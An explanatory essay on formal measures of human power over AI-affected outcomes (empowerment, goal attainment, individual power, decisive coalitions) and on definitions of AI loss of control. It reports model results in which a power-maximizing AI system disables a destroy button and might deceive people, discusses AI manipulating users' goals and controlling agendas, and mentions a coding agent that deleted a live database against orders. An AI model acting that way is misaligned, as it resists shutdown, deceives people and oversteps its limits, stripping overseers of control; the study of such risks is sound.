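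A client can't tell her architect what she doesn't know herself. She may find out that she dislikes an open kitchen only after cooking in one for a winter, and even the fastest channel to the architect would not have helped. A delegate can partly deal with this by starting with changes that are easy to undo.

When a delegate is wrong about its client's preferences, its abilities work against her. A thermostat that reads her dial ten degrees too high will keep the room ten degrees too warm, and the better it is at cancelling draughts, the more reliably it will do so. With a poor thermostat, the room would at least cool to a comfortable temperature sometimes, when someone left a door open. It may not be enough for a powerful delegate to be right nine times in ten. If it makes a single, irreversible decision, and a mistake would be more than nine times as bad as success would be good, the client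 does better on average by not starting it.

Most of this damage is reversible as long as the client can still change the target. But the perfect regulator in Ashby's diagram has two inputs, the controller's wishes and disturbances, and it transmits the wishes in full while blocking all disturbances. If it treats the client's complaints as disturbances, it will cancel them along with the draughts. The mutual information between her later actions and the room's temperature will then be zero.

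## Why a large range of possible effects can leave people without what they want

Empowerment counts the results a person can reliably produce, whether or not anyone wants them. Suppose a woman has a panel of 1,000 switches that each change the colour of one tile on a wall. She can set them in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, so the panel gives her 1,000 bits of empowerment. But she may need food, heat, light or a doctor, and the switches provide none of these. She would be far better off with a panel of four buttons, one for each need, even though it would give her only 2 bits of empowerment.

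In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove how empowerment relates to two measures that take goals into account. This matters in practice because several research groups have proposed AI assistants that try to keep their users' empowerment high. If an assistant could connect only one of the two panels, and its only goal was high empowerment, it would connect the switches.

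### Goal attainment and individual power

Goal attainment is the probability that a person would reach a given goal if they pursued it. Heitzig and Potham (2026) use it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* to design an objective for AI systems. Their version gives a goal a lower value the longer it takes to reach. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a goal that someone is certain to reach in three steps counts as 0.73. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also allow a factor of 1, which gives the undiscounted probability. The examples below use a factor of 1.

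The woman with the four buttons has 100% attainment for "doctor" even on a day when she is healthy, because attainment measures what would happen if she wanted one. Calculating it requires a model of how she would act for each goal, and the model can include ignorance and mistakes. If the buttons have no labels and she may press only one, she will choose at random, so her attainment is 25% for each goal. Her empowerment is still 2 bits, because channel capacity doesn't depend on whether she knows what the buttons do.

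Individual power combines the attainments C(g) of all the goals on a list:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, so the four labelled buttons give 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a set of axioms. For example, adding an unreachable goal to the list must not change a person's power, and power over two unrelated matters must add up. To reward reliability, another axiom requires individual power to rise when some attainment moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, which forces the exponent ζ above 1.

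One person can attain two goals with certainty but has no chance at two others, while a second person has a 50% chance at each of the four. With ζ = 1, both have 1 bit. With ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham consider a natural choice, the first still has 1 bit and the second has none. Whether reliability should count for more is debatable. If each of the four goals is equally likely to be the one needed, both people will get what they need half the time, and some would rather have a chance at everything than no chance of, for example, seeing a doctor.

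### How much events reveal about a goal

The third measure, goal revelation, is how much an observer learns about a person's goal by watching what happens. The person pursues one of N goals, which the observer considers equally likely. Revelation is the mutual information between the goal and the course of events, so it can't exceed log₂ N. It is 2 bits with the four labelled buttons, because anyone who sees the doctor arrive knows what the woman wanted, and zero with unlabelled buttons, because she presses at random and the result doesn't depend on what she needs.

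Revelation can fall short for two reasons. Different goals may lead to the same behaviour. A voter might have any of a hundred hopes for her country, but if the ballot has only two candidates, her vote can reveal at most one bit of information about those hopes. Different behaviours may also lead to the same events, as when faulty buttons sometimes deliver the wrong thing.

### From attainment to empowerment

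Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

For the first inequality, suppose each of the four buttons works nine times in ten. An observer can guess that the woman wanted whatever she got. As long as no course of events satisfies two goals at once, this guess is right at least as often as she succeeds, which is 90% of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard result, says how much uncertainty such a guess can leave. If the guess is wrong with probability e, the remaining uncertainty is at most

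h(e) + e log₂(N − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. The first term covers whether the guess is wrong, and the second covers which of the other goals was the true one. Here they come to 0.47 + 0.16 = 0.63 bits, so events must reveal at least 1.37 of the 2 bits.

The floor rises with individual power but isn't equal to it. With ζ = 1, the woman's individual power is log₂ 3.6, or 1.85 bits. If a faulty button delivers one of the other three things at random, her empowerment is only 1.37 bits. Both quantities are in bits, but individual power is the logarithm of a sum of success rates rather than a measure of information, so it can exceed empowerment.

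The second inequality needs directed information, which adds up what a person's actions tell about each new event beyond what earlier events already told. Unlike plain mutual information, it gives no credit for opening an umbrella once the rain has started. A goal can affect events only through the actions of the person who holds it, so events can't reveal more about the goal than her actions convey. (The usual data-processing inequality doesn't cover this case, because events also affect her later actions. James Massey proved a version in 1990 that does.)

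Actions can also convey information unrelated to the goal. If someone wants tea and tosses a coin to choose between a red cup and a blue one, the colour adds one bit of directed information but reveals nothing about whether she wanted tea or coffee. If her goal and the events so far fully determine what she does, directed information equals revelation.

The last inequality holds because empowerment is defined as a maximum over all ways of behaving, and the person's actual behaviour is one of them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a broad form of empowerment, which allows the person to respond to events along the way and counts the whole course of events, not just the final state.

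The proof of the chain assumes that everyone can see the full state of the world and that each goal is settled within a fixed number of steps. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that the AI model Claude carried out the derivations under one author's direction. The proofs are short and rest on standard results, so readers can check them.

### Useless switches and rewired buttons

High attainment guarantees high revelation, and high revelation guarantees high empowerment. Neither guarantee holds in reverse.

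| Panel | Empowerment (bits) | Revelation (bits) | Attainment of each goal | Individual power, ζ = 1 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tile switches | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | minus infinity |
| Four buttons, all working | 2 | 2 | 100% | 2 |
| Four buttons, each right nine times in ten | 1.37 | 1.37 | 90% | 1.85 |
| Four buttons without labels | 2 | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| Four buttons, all rewired | 2 | 2 | 0% | minus infinity |

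Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a smaller version of the tile panel to prove that the first failure occurs. At each of three steps, a person can flip one of seven switches or wait, which makes eight choices per step and 9 bits in all. The alternative is a hall with four rooms, each of which fulfils one of her goals. She can enter any room at any of the three steps or stay in the hall, so there are 13 possible courses of events, or 3.70 bits. Empowerment is higher with the switches, though they fulfil none of her goals, and adding switches or steps can make the difference as large as one likes.

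In the second failure, someone rewires the four buttons so that each delivers the wrong thing. The woman presses "food" and a doctor arrives. She never gets what she wants, but an observer who knows the wiring can still work out exactly what it was, so revelation is 2 bits. Mutual information doesn't change when someone swaps the labels, so no formula based on revelation alone can guarantee any attainment.

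The proof holds her behaviour fixed, so it makes the rewired panel seem worse than it is. Only nine rewirings send all four buttons to wrong things, so she could identify hers with 3.2 bits of information. She could then choose the right buttons, and her attainment would return to 100%. The tiles can't feed her, however much she knows about them. If the panel's wiring changed at random among these nine before every press, she could never learn it. Revelation would then fall to 0.42 bits, because an observer who saw a doctor arrive would learn only that she had wanted something else.

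### How often the measures agree

Both failures occur in examples designed to produce them. To see how the measures compare in ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In every state a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, and each outcome was a goal. The simulation drew each action's outcome probabilities at random, and the person always chose the action most likely to produce her goal.

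The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.59 bits and revelation was 0.50 bits, and individual power guaranteed at least 0.27 bits. Identifying one goal out of five takes 2.32 bits. Of these, 1.69 were lost to noise and another 0.14 were lost because two goals required the same action.

Empowerment and revelation picked the same state as the best of the 50 in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. Two unrelated scores would agree on the best state only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. Near misses were also common. The state with the highest floor ranked, on average, at the 96th percentile for revelation. Agreement was weaker in larger environments. Empowerment and revelation ordered about 93% of pairs of states the same way with three outcomes and four actions, and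 about 85% with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that these figures are close to a best case, because there were no useless outcomes and no rewired controls. Real environments are full of outcomes nobody cares about, so an assistant that maximized empowerment would probably do worse in them.

Attainment is hard to observe directly, since it includes goals that people didn't pursue. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive a second floor on revelation from two averages that a company could calculate from records of how people use its system. One is how often users achieve the goal they pursue, and the other is how often events would satisfy a goal picked at random from the list. If users succeed 80% of the time and a random goal would be satisfied 20% of the time, events reveal at least 1.2 bits about what users wanted. If users always fail, the formula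 still gives 0.32 bits, so the result has to be read alongside the success rate. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the floor to monitor a system but not to train it, because rewarding a system based on a measurement makes that measurement unreliable. The records must also show what each user was trying to do, which may be the hardest part to collect.

### Counting options

Economists and philosophers had a similar dispute about freedom. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank menus of options by the freedom they offer. They proposed three axioms:

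- Any two menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
- A menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with just one of them.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change which offers more freedom.

Only ranking menus by their number of options satisfies all three axioms, and Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this a "naive principle". Tea alone offers as much freedom as milk alone, so adding coffee to both shows that tea and coffee offer as much as milk and coffee. Coffee alone offers as much as juice alone, so adding milk to both shows that milk and coffee offer as much as milk and juice. Tea and coffee therefore offer as much freedom as milk and juice, and the same steps work for larger menus. By the second axiom, a longer menu then offers more freedom than a shorter one.

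Without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results, so it ranks situations as Pattanaik and Xu's theorem requires. The decorative switches give higher empowerment because there are more tile patterns than buttons.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, relaxes the axioms one at a time to find which of them requires measuring freedom by counting options. If adding a second option need not increase freedom, the only new ranking allowed is one that treats all menus as equal. If removing an option that two menus share may also change how they rank, the count can have a ceiling, so that options beyond, say, the tenth add no freedom. The first axiom is the most responsible for the counting result, because it treats a lone good option and a lone terrible one as equal.

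Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, objects to leaving out the value of the options. He focuses on people's real freedom to achieve things they value and have reason to value. For example, owning a bicycle doesn't give everyone the same freedom to get around, because some people can't ride one. Individual power addresses half of this objection, because it counts what people can attain rather than what they own. But one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms treats all goals alike, so being able to call a doctor counts for no more than being able to turn on the light.

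Valuing a menu only by its best option would go too far the other way. Foster's example is Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. On that view, she would be just as free if engineering were the only job open to her as if she chose it from a wide range. Foster argues that the other jobs may matter even to someone who cares only about the outcome, because Jill may not yet know what she will want. One menu then offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference she might come to have. If she might have any preference at all, a count based on this idea becomes the same as Pattanaik and Xu's. Counting options therefore suits an observer who knows nothing about what a person might want, but most observers know at least that hardly anyone would want the tiles more than food.

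The philosopher Ian Carter defends measuring freedom without first valuing the options. He argues that freedom has non-specific value, meaning value that doesn't depend on how good it is to be free to do any particular thing. This makes it meaningful to ask how free someone is overall, and Carter would answer by measuring the extent of the combinations of actions open to them. Liberals have a particular reason to want such a measure, because a state that is supposed to be neutral between its citizens' ways of life needs a way to tell whether a law makes people less free without judging what they want to do. Some of Carter's critics prefer a measure that also counts the value of the options.

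Even if Carter is right, the woman should choose the four buttons, because non-specific value needn't be the only value. She can grant that a thousand switches make her freer in one respect and still prefer to eat. The disagreement matters more when the options are closer in value, or when someone else is choosing for her and doesn't know what she needs.

### Goals that someone else has shaped

In the cases so far, people have pursued their own goals. Foster describes three ways Jill might become a teacher without choosing freely. Society might remove engineering from her options, an official might pick the job for her, or a local chieftain might pressure her into adopting his preferences.

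Suppose there are four careers. If society closes engineering to women, Jill's attainment of that goal falls to zero and her individual power falls from 2 bits to 1.58. If an official assigns the job, her wishes no longer affect it, and revelation is zero. But if the chieftain changes what she wants, all four careers remain open and she would succeed at whichever she pursued. Her individual power is still 2 bits, the maximum for four careers, and so is revelation if the observer considers each goal equally likely. If the chieftain can make her want any of the four, he attains each of his four goals for her with certainty, so his individual power over her career is also 2 bits.

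Individual power can reflect a loss even when people have adapted to it. Sen notes that a disabled man who can't move about freely may have come to terms with it and be content. A survey of his satisfaction would miss what he lacks, but his individual power score would reflect it as long as free movement is on the list of goals, because the score includes goals he has given up.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that AI systems could change people's goals even while faithfully serving them. They also warn against relying on people's sense of being in control, which can be mistaken. Their proposed measure of agency adds up a value f for each goal that would promote a person's well-being, where f reflects how good the goal is and how well the person can achieve it. If an action reduces f for a goal, the measure applies a penalty by multiplying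 the remaining value by a weight.

Suppose three goals are worth 5 each, for a total of 15. An action that raises one to 12 and lowers the others to 2 would bring the total to 16, an apparent gain. Giving the two goals that lost value a weight of one half makes the total 12 + 1 + 1 = 14, so the action counts as a loss. But as written, the formula fails when it is most needed. If the action raises one goal to 16 and destroys the other two, their value is already zero, so the weight has no effect and the total of 16 counts as a gain. Subtracting a penalty for the value lost would avoid this.

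Mitelut and colleagues then simulate a person who repeatedly chooses among four options with the same average reward. At first the value she places on each option drifts at random, and over 10,000 steps she chooses all four about equally often. Next, an AI system recommends the option it expects her to value most, and each recommendation slightly raises the value she places on that option. Although each increase is only 1/200 the size of the random drift, she ends up choosing one option almost every time. An AI system that knows only her original values also narrows her choices, but more slowly.

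The nudge has a larger effect than its ratio of 1/200 might lead one to expect, because random steps largely cancel out. Over 10,000 steps, random steps of typical size 1 move a value by about 100, while nudges of 1/200 that all go in the same direction move it by 50. The nudges also go to whichever option the AI system currently ranks first, which helps that option stay ahead.

The result follows from the assumption that recommendations change what people value, so the simulation isn't evidence that real systems do this. The simulation also doesn't distinguish manipulation from good advice. Someone whose friend introduces her to a wonderful restaurant may stop going to three others, and few would say that she has lost control. In the simulation, the options were equally rewarding to begin with, so nothing about them justified the narrowing of choices. But the woman's individual power would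 be the same before and after, since all four options remain within her reach, and she even receives more reward than she would without the AI system.

Mitelut and colleagues also test a hard limit on how much the AI system may change the value of any option. The limit keeps choices more varied, but they call this result trivial, and such a limit would also block good advice. To detect manipulation, a measure would have to include where goals come from. Some influence on goals is normal, though, and Jill's parents and teachers shaped her wishes too. Whether the chieftain's pressure was worse depends on factors such as threats, deception and whether she could have heard other opinions, and her score includes none of these.

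### What a measure without goals is still good for

The main advantage of goal-free measures is that they don't need a list of human goals. Measuring individual power doesn't require knowing what a particular person wants, which Heitzig and Potham think may be impossible to establish, but it does require a list of what people might want. They suggest deriving one from large language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about human aims. Whoever chooses the list can change the score. If the list counts every pattern of tiles as a separate goal, the decorative switches give a person 1,000 bits of individual power. If it omits heat, the score won't fall when the heating stops. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI system told to maximize individual power could exploit the choice of list.

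If the woman lost the heating, her empowerment would fall even if nobody had thought to list heating, provided the sensors include a thermometer. But the loss may be hard to see among everything else the measure counts. If she has both panels, her empowerment is 1,002 bits. Losing all four buttons would reduce it by 0.2%, while losing ten tile switches would reduce it by 1%.

A low empowerment figure is more informative than a high one. Empowerment is at the top of the chain, so it limits everything below it. Someone with only one bit of empowerment can't attain four separate goals more than 81% of the time on average, whatever the goals are and however skilfully she acts. An auditor could be sure of that limit without knowing what she wants, but couldn't tell from a figure of 1,000 bits whether she could get a meal.

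## Adding up control across people

In the referendum of 8 billion voters, the individual shares didn't add up to the one bit being decided. The staircase lamp has the same problem when there is a person at each switch. Suppose both people can see the lamp and decide at the same moment whether to press. If we score each person as if the other does nothing, each has one bit of control, so the total is two bits, although whether the lamp is on or off is only one bit.

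If we instead calculate each person's score by assuming that the other presses at random, with even odds, both people have zero bits, although they could control the lamp completely if they agreed on who should press. This problem arises even when people choose independently, so it is separate from the correlation that makes benwr's total only an upper limit.

### Agents that get in each other's way

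Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, calculate empowerment for agents that disturb one another. They treat each agent's own actions as a signal and everyone else's as noise. In the simplest case, with one quantity to control, an agent's empowerment is

E = ½ log₂(1 + S / (N + J))

where S is the strength of its own effect, N is ordinary noise and J is the interference from others. With S = 15 and N = 1, an agent on its own has 2 bits. If a neighbour adds interference of 4, it has 1 bit. If both agents then become ten times as strong, each has only 1.11 bits, because the interference has grown along with the signal.

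Each agent's best mix of actions depends on what the others do, so the calculation updates each agent's mix in turn until none can raise its own empowerment by changing its mix. Shah and colleagues then simulate agents that always move towards higher empowerment.

Their smallest example has two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent can turn only its own hinge and senses only its own angle. When one agent is much stronger, it tends to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon holds the weaker one back. When their strengths are similar, both can get upright and have high empowerment, though generally less than when one dominates. If the right-hand agent instead works to raise the left-hand agent's empowerment, the left one gets upright at strengths too low for it to do so alone.

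In a simulated flock of 125 agents that tend to line up with their neighbours, average empowerment falls steadily as they all turn the same way. When each agent acts to keep its own empowerment high, the flock splits into two streams moving in opposite directions. Shah and colleagues also have 99 of 100 agents maximize the empowerment of the remaining one, the leader. The leader's empowerment rises, and it moves against the flock while the others line up with each other and give up their own freedom of direction.

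The calculation relies on approximations, such as treating each agent's actions as small nudges to a system that would otherwise run by itself. It models pendulums and flocks, not societies. But it is a clear warning that an AI assistant may raise its user's empowerment while reducing that of everyone nearby.

### A total that gives more weight to the weak

Suppose ten households each have 3 bits of individual power, so that each can attain any of eight goals. One of them then buys the valley's only well. The other nine fall to 2 bits, or four goals each, while the owner rises to 13 bits. The sum of their scores rises from 30 bits to 31, although nine of the ten households have lost half their options.

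Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a total that would fall in this case. In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham derive a version of it from axioms:

- The total depends only on people's individual power, and it doesn't matter who has which score.
- It rises if anyone's power rises and nobody's falls.
- If one person's power is the same in two situations, its level doesn't affect which of the two ranks higher.
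- Adding a person with unlimited power leaves the total unchanged.
- Discounting everyone's chances of reaching their goals by the same factor doesn't change which situation ranks higher.
- Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total, as long as the stronger one doesn't end up below the other.
- When there is only one person, power over unrelated matters adds up.

The only formula that satisfies all of them, apart from the choice of unit, is

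P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where I is a person's individual power, the sum runs over everyone, and ξ (a positive number) sets how much extra weight the weak get. The exponential comes mainly from the axiom about discounting. Multiplying all of a person's attainments by the same factor lowers I by a fixed number of bits, so the ranking has to stay the same when everyone loses that number. The axiom about unlimited power then requires each person's term to shrink to nothing as their power grows.

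With ξ = 1, the total for the ten households falls from −0.32 to −1.17 when one of them buys the well. A negative total is normal, because P falls as the number of people grows and as their power shrinks. If all 8 billion people had equal power, each would need about 33 bits for the total to reach zero.

When ξ = 1 and people can attain their goals with certainty, each person's term is one divided by the number of goals they can attain. If a landlord can attain eight goals and a tenant two, the sum is 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625, and P = −log₂ 0.625 ≈ 0.68.

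| Landlord (bits) | Tenant (bits) | Plain sum | P with ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 1.42 |
| unlimited | 1 | unlimited | 1.00 |
| unlimited | 0 | unlimited | 0.00 |

Moving one bit from the landlord to the tenant raises P to 1.00, and even unlimited power for the landlord would raise it no further. The landlord loses four goals and the tenant gains two, so P rises even though the pair can attain fewer goals between them.

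If the tenant loses his last bit, nothing the landlord gains can make up for it. But this protection weakens quickly as more people benefit. Heitzig and Potham prove that taking one person from 1 bit to zero can't be offset by gains to k others who start with 1 bit each, if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, the limit is one other person. If two others each go from 1 bit to more than 2, the total rises despite the loss. Protecting one person's last bit against gains to everyone else alive takes a ξ of about 33, and the total then depends almost entirely on whoever has the least power. Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but with ξ = 1 it may seem too weak in a large population.

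The formula also works poorly when people are born or die. Every additional person whose power isn't unlimited lowers the total. With 2 bits each, two people give a total of 1.00 and three give 0.42. A plague would therefore raise the total if the analyst removed the dead from the list, and lower it if the analyst kept them on the list with zero power. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of this kind in very large settings, along with disputes about who counts as human.

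Adding up over time and uncertainty works in much the same way. Their full formula is

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηP))^ρ]

where E is the average over possible futures, the sum runs over present and future moments, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The axioms allow versions that favour steady power over time and versions that don't. Heitzig and Potham choose the steady kind (η above zero) because of the incentives it gives an AI system, and they choose aversion to uncertainty (ρ above zero) for the same reason. With η = 1, ρ = 1 and no discounting, two periods at P = 2 score 1 bit, while one at 4 followed by one at 0 scores −0.09. For a single period, a coin toss between P = 4 and P = 0 scores 0.91, less than a guaranteed P = 1.

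### What an AI system maximizing the total would do

Heitzig and Potham propose that an AI system favour actions with higher scores but not always choose the highest-scoring one, since the metric is bound to miss some aspects of power. They then work out how such a system would behave in small models.

The system would limit the number of options it offers. People make more mistakes with a longer menu, and past some length the mistakes outweigh the benefit of extra options. Under one standard model of imperfect choice, a fairly careful person would get about 19 options, which still seems too many. She would pick the one she wanted only 53% of the time, because the formula trades a lot of accuracy for a wider choice.

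The system would also ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong command one time in ten, and each step of delay reduces the value of reaching a goal by 1%. If the system obeys immediately, her attainment is 0.89. Asking her to confirm once raises it to 0.96. A second confirmation lowers it slightly, because of the delay and because she may get a confirmation wrong. The system would also commit in advance to responding predictably to commands, since people can plan better when they know what it will do.

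The system's response to being switched off is more troubling. In a model with a pause button and a destroy button, Heitzig and Potham find that the system would usually disable the destroy button. It would leave the pause button working unless the person was too likely to use either button or relied too much on its help. Destroying the system is one of the goals on the person's list, so the formula counts disabling the destroy button as a loss, but it counts the permanent loss of the system's help as a larger one.

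Other predictions are hypotheses that Heitzig and Potham haven't analysed formally. The system would usually split resources equally. But if half a course of medicine cures nobody, giving one patient the full course scores higher than giving two patients half each. The system might also deceive people about each other, for example by convincing each of two herders that the other will graze lightly, if that led both to spare the pasture. It might gain more power for itself than it gives to people. The total doesn't include the system's own power, so a widening gap in power between people and machines wouldn't lower it as long as people's scores didn't fall.

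### Who can settle a choice

Individual scores can miss some of the control people have over decisions they make together. Suppose a committee of five votes yes or no by majority, and each member assumes the other four vote by tossing coins. A member gets the result she wants 69% of the time, compared with 50% for someone with no vote. Any three members who agree always get the result they want. Heitzig and Potham mention in passing that one could also measure the power of groups.

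In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) start from groups, using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn conflicting preferences into one decision. A coalition is decisive if its members' agreement is enough to settle a choice, and minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them.

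In the committee of five, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are 10 such coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems take over seats.

| Humans | AI systems | All-human coalitions | Mixed | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When AI systems replace humans one at a time on a five-member committee that decides by majority vote, the number of minimal winning coalitions stays at ten, each with three members. Only their composition changes. The first AI system reduces the number of all-human coalitions from ten to four. With two AI systems, the three remaining humans can still decide on their own if they all agree. With three, the humans can't win a vote without an AI system's support, while the AI systems can win without any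 human's support.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three routes by which AI can erode people's say: disenfranchisement, AI enfranchisement and control of the agenda. The table combines the first two, because each new AI member takes a human's seat. With disenfranchisement alone, fewer humans take part. If the committee shrinks from five people to three and then to one, the number of minimal coalitions falls from 10 to 3 to 1, and all of them are still human. With AI enfranchisement alone, AI systems join without replacing anyone. If four join the original five people, a majority is five votes, and only one of the 126 minimal coalitions is all-human. No person has lost a seat, but the humans now have to be unanimous to win without AI support.

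The counts also leave out correlation between members unless the analyst looks for it. Suppose the two AI members in the third row are copies of one model and always vote alike. If the three humans vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way, the AI pair decides the result 75% of the time and each human decides it 25% of the time. Listing the five seats separately hides this, so an analyst would have to treat the copies as one member with two votes.

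Moon and Boudreaux also identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. If that coalition consists of AI systems, humans no longer have a say in anything the model covers. But taken literally, the description also fits five people who decide everything unanimously, since their only decisive coalition is the whole group. So we have to consider the size and membership of the coalitions as well as their number.

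The count does not imply that the end state is permanent, because a coalition that can decide everything can also decide to share power again. But there are practical reasons to expect the end state to last. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says that AI systems in control might not choose to hand power back, that people might have lost the skills to take over, and that removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated.

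### Choosing the agenda

An AI system can determine a committee's decisions without having a vote. Suppose five people have to choose between a hospital, a school and a road. Two rank them hospital, school, road; two rank them school, road, hospital; and one ranks them road, hospital, school. The hospital beats the school by three votes to two, the school beats the road by four to one, and the road beats the hospital by three to two.

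An AI system sets the order of the ballots but has no vote, so all 10 minimal coalitions still consist only of humans. Yet whoever sets the order picks the winner, as long as the members vote for what they prefer at each step. If the committee first chooses between the hospital and the school, the hospital wins that vote and then loses to the road. If it starts with the school and the road, the hospital wins in the end, and if it starts with the road and the hospital, the school does.

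Preferences don't often form such a neat cycle. If one project would beat each of the others, changing the order of the votes doesn't stop it from winning, but leaving it off the ballot does. Boudreaux calls this kind of influence "practically invisible", because voters never learn of the missing options.

Moon and Boudreaux treat agenda control as a separate route of erosion and recommend that researchers build tests of whether AI systems shape which alternatives reach human decision-makers. The count can also include agenda control if we ask who can secure each of the original options, not just those on the ballot. Suppose an AI system cuts ten options to two before the five people vote. Securing an option now requires the system to keep it on the ballot and three people to vote for it. There are still 10 minimal coalitions, but each now has four members, including the AI system, so the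 system can block any option but can't force one through.

This recount needs a record of what the system discarded. With that record, an auditor could show the committee a sample of the rejected options and see how often its members preferred them to those on the ballot. The same test would work on human officials, who have long drawn up shortlists for the people who formally decide.

### Could anyone calculate this for a society?

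The two approaches can give different results for the same committee. If five AI systems hold all the seats but always poll five citizens and follow the majority, every coalition consists of AI systems, yet each citizen gets the result she wants 69% of the time. Now suppose five humans hold the seats, but three of them always vote as a bloc. All 10 formal coalitions consist of humans, but the two members outside the bloc get the result they want no more often than people without a vote. Heitzig and Potham's measure would count those two members' loss. It would miss the citizens' dependence on the AI systems following the poll, unless its model of the future included some chance that the systems would stop.

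Heitzig and Potham's measure also needs far more data, because it requires a list of possible goals and the models used to calculate individual power for everyone in the society. A person's chance of success depends on what others want, so the calculation also averages over others' possible goals. Five people with four possible goals each have 1,024 combinations. Random sampling could make the averages manageable, but it can't supply the models. Heitzig and Potham leave methods for large models to later work and call for independent attempts to break the approach. They also haven't studied how one person's choices affect another person's power, which may be most of the problem for a whole society.

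Coalitions are easier to count where written rules settle decisions. A council of 100 has about 10²⁹ minimal majorities of 51, but they can be counted with a formula instead of listed one by one. The share of them that is all-human can still be misleading. If ten members are AI systems, that share is only about one in 2,100, even though any 51 of the 90 humans can win a vote without AI support. The share also isn't comparable with the share in a committee of five. The number of humans who can dissent before the rest need AI support, which is 39 here, is more informative.

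Written rules also cover only part of what matters. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) is one attempt to extend them. It points out that collective decisions come up repeatedly while developers build a machine-learning system, and uses social choice theory to analyse how people could control those decisions together. But no vote settles the price of bread, which words go out of fashion or how many firms replace their clerks with software. These results come from millions of separate choices, and there is often no body whose agreement would be enough to change them. A large enough group of bakers could set the price of bread if they all agreed, but calling them a decisive coalition is not very informative when they cannot reach or enforce an agreement. Heitzig and Potham's measure can include these cases in principle, because more expensive bread reduces what people can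 attain whether or not anyone decided to raise the price.

Many decisions fall in between, with a person formally in charge and an AI system making recommendations. For these, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override the system, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks the system handles. Suppose a loan officer overrides one recommendation in a thousand. She is formally the only decisive member, but the low rate could mean that the system is good or that she has stopped checking. If she handles 400 applications in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, which makes the second explanation more likely. Her bank could find out by adding some applications with obvious errors and counting how many she catches.

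## What is lost when control is lost

A city that buys its food through an automated ordering system could lose control of the system, so that officials can no longer correct it or switch it off. It could also lose control of its food supply, so that residents can no longer get enough to eat. People call both "loss of control", but either can happen without the other. The system might keep the shops stocked with what people want even after officials lose the ability to correct it, or it might follow bad orders from its operators and leave the shops without food.

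Definitions written for AI policy are mostly about the system. Empowerment, goal attainment and individual power are about the people.

### When people can no longer constrain an AI system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, defines loss-of-control scenarios as those in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Under this definition, an AI system that obeys a single dictator is still under control, however little say everyone else has. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same definition for planning emergency responses, and adds that an irreversible loss could mean the "complete marginalization of humanity" rather than extinction.

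The report's 2025 edition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, pointed out that this left it unclear whether a loss of control would count if recovery were possible but extremely expensive. The 2026 wording includes such cases. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is much broader and covers any loss of the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that deleted a live database after its user had told it to change nothing. That arguably meets the European definition, but not the report's, since regaining control was easy.

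*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers cases where people passively cede control and cases where AI systems actively undermine it. According to the paper, current evidence concerns component capabilities and does not show that today's systems could cause a full loss of control.

Stix and colleagues propose sorting such events by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both stopping the AI system from doing more and halting whatever it has already set in motion. If the city's ordering system sends out contaminated flour, switching it off prevents further orders but doesn't remove the flour already in the shops.

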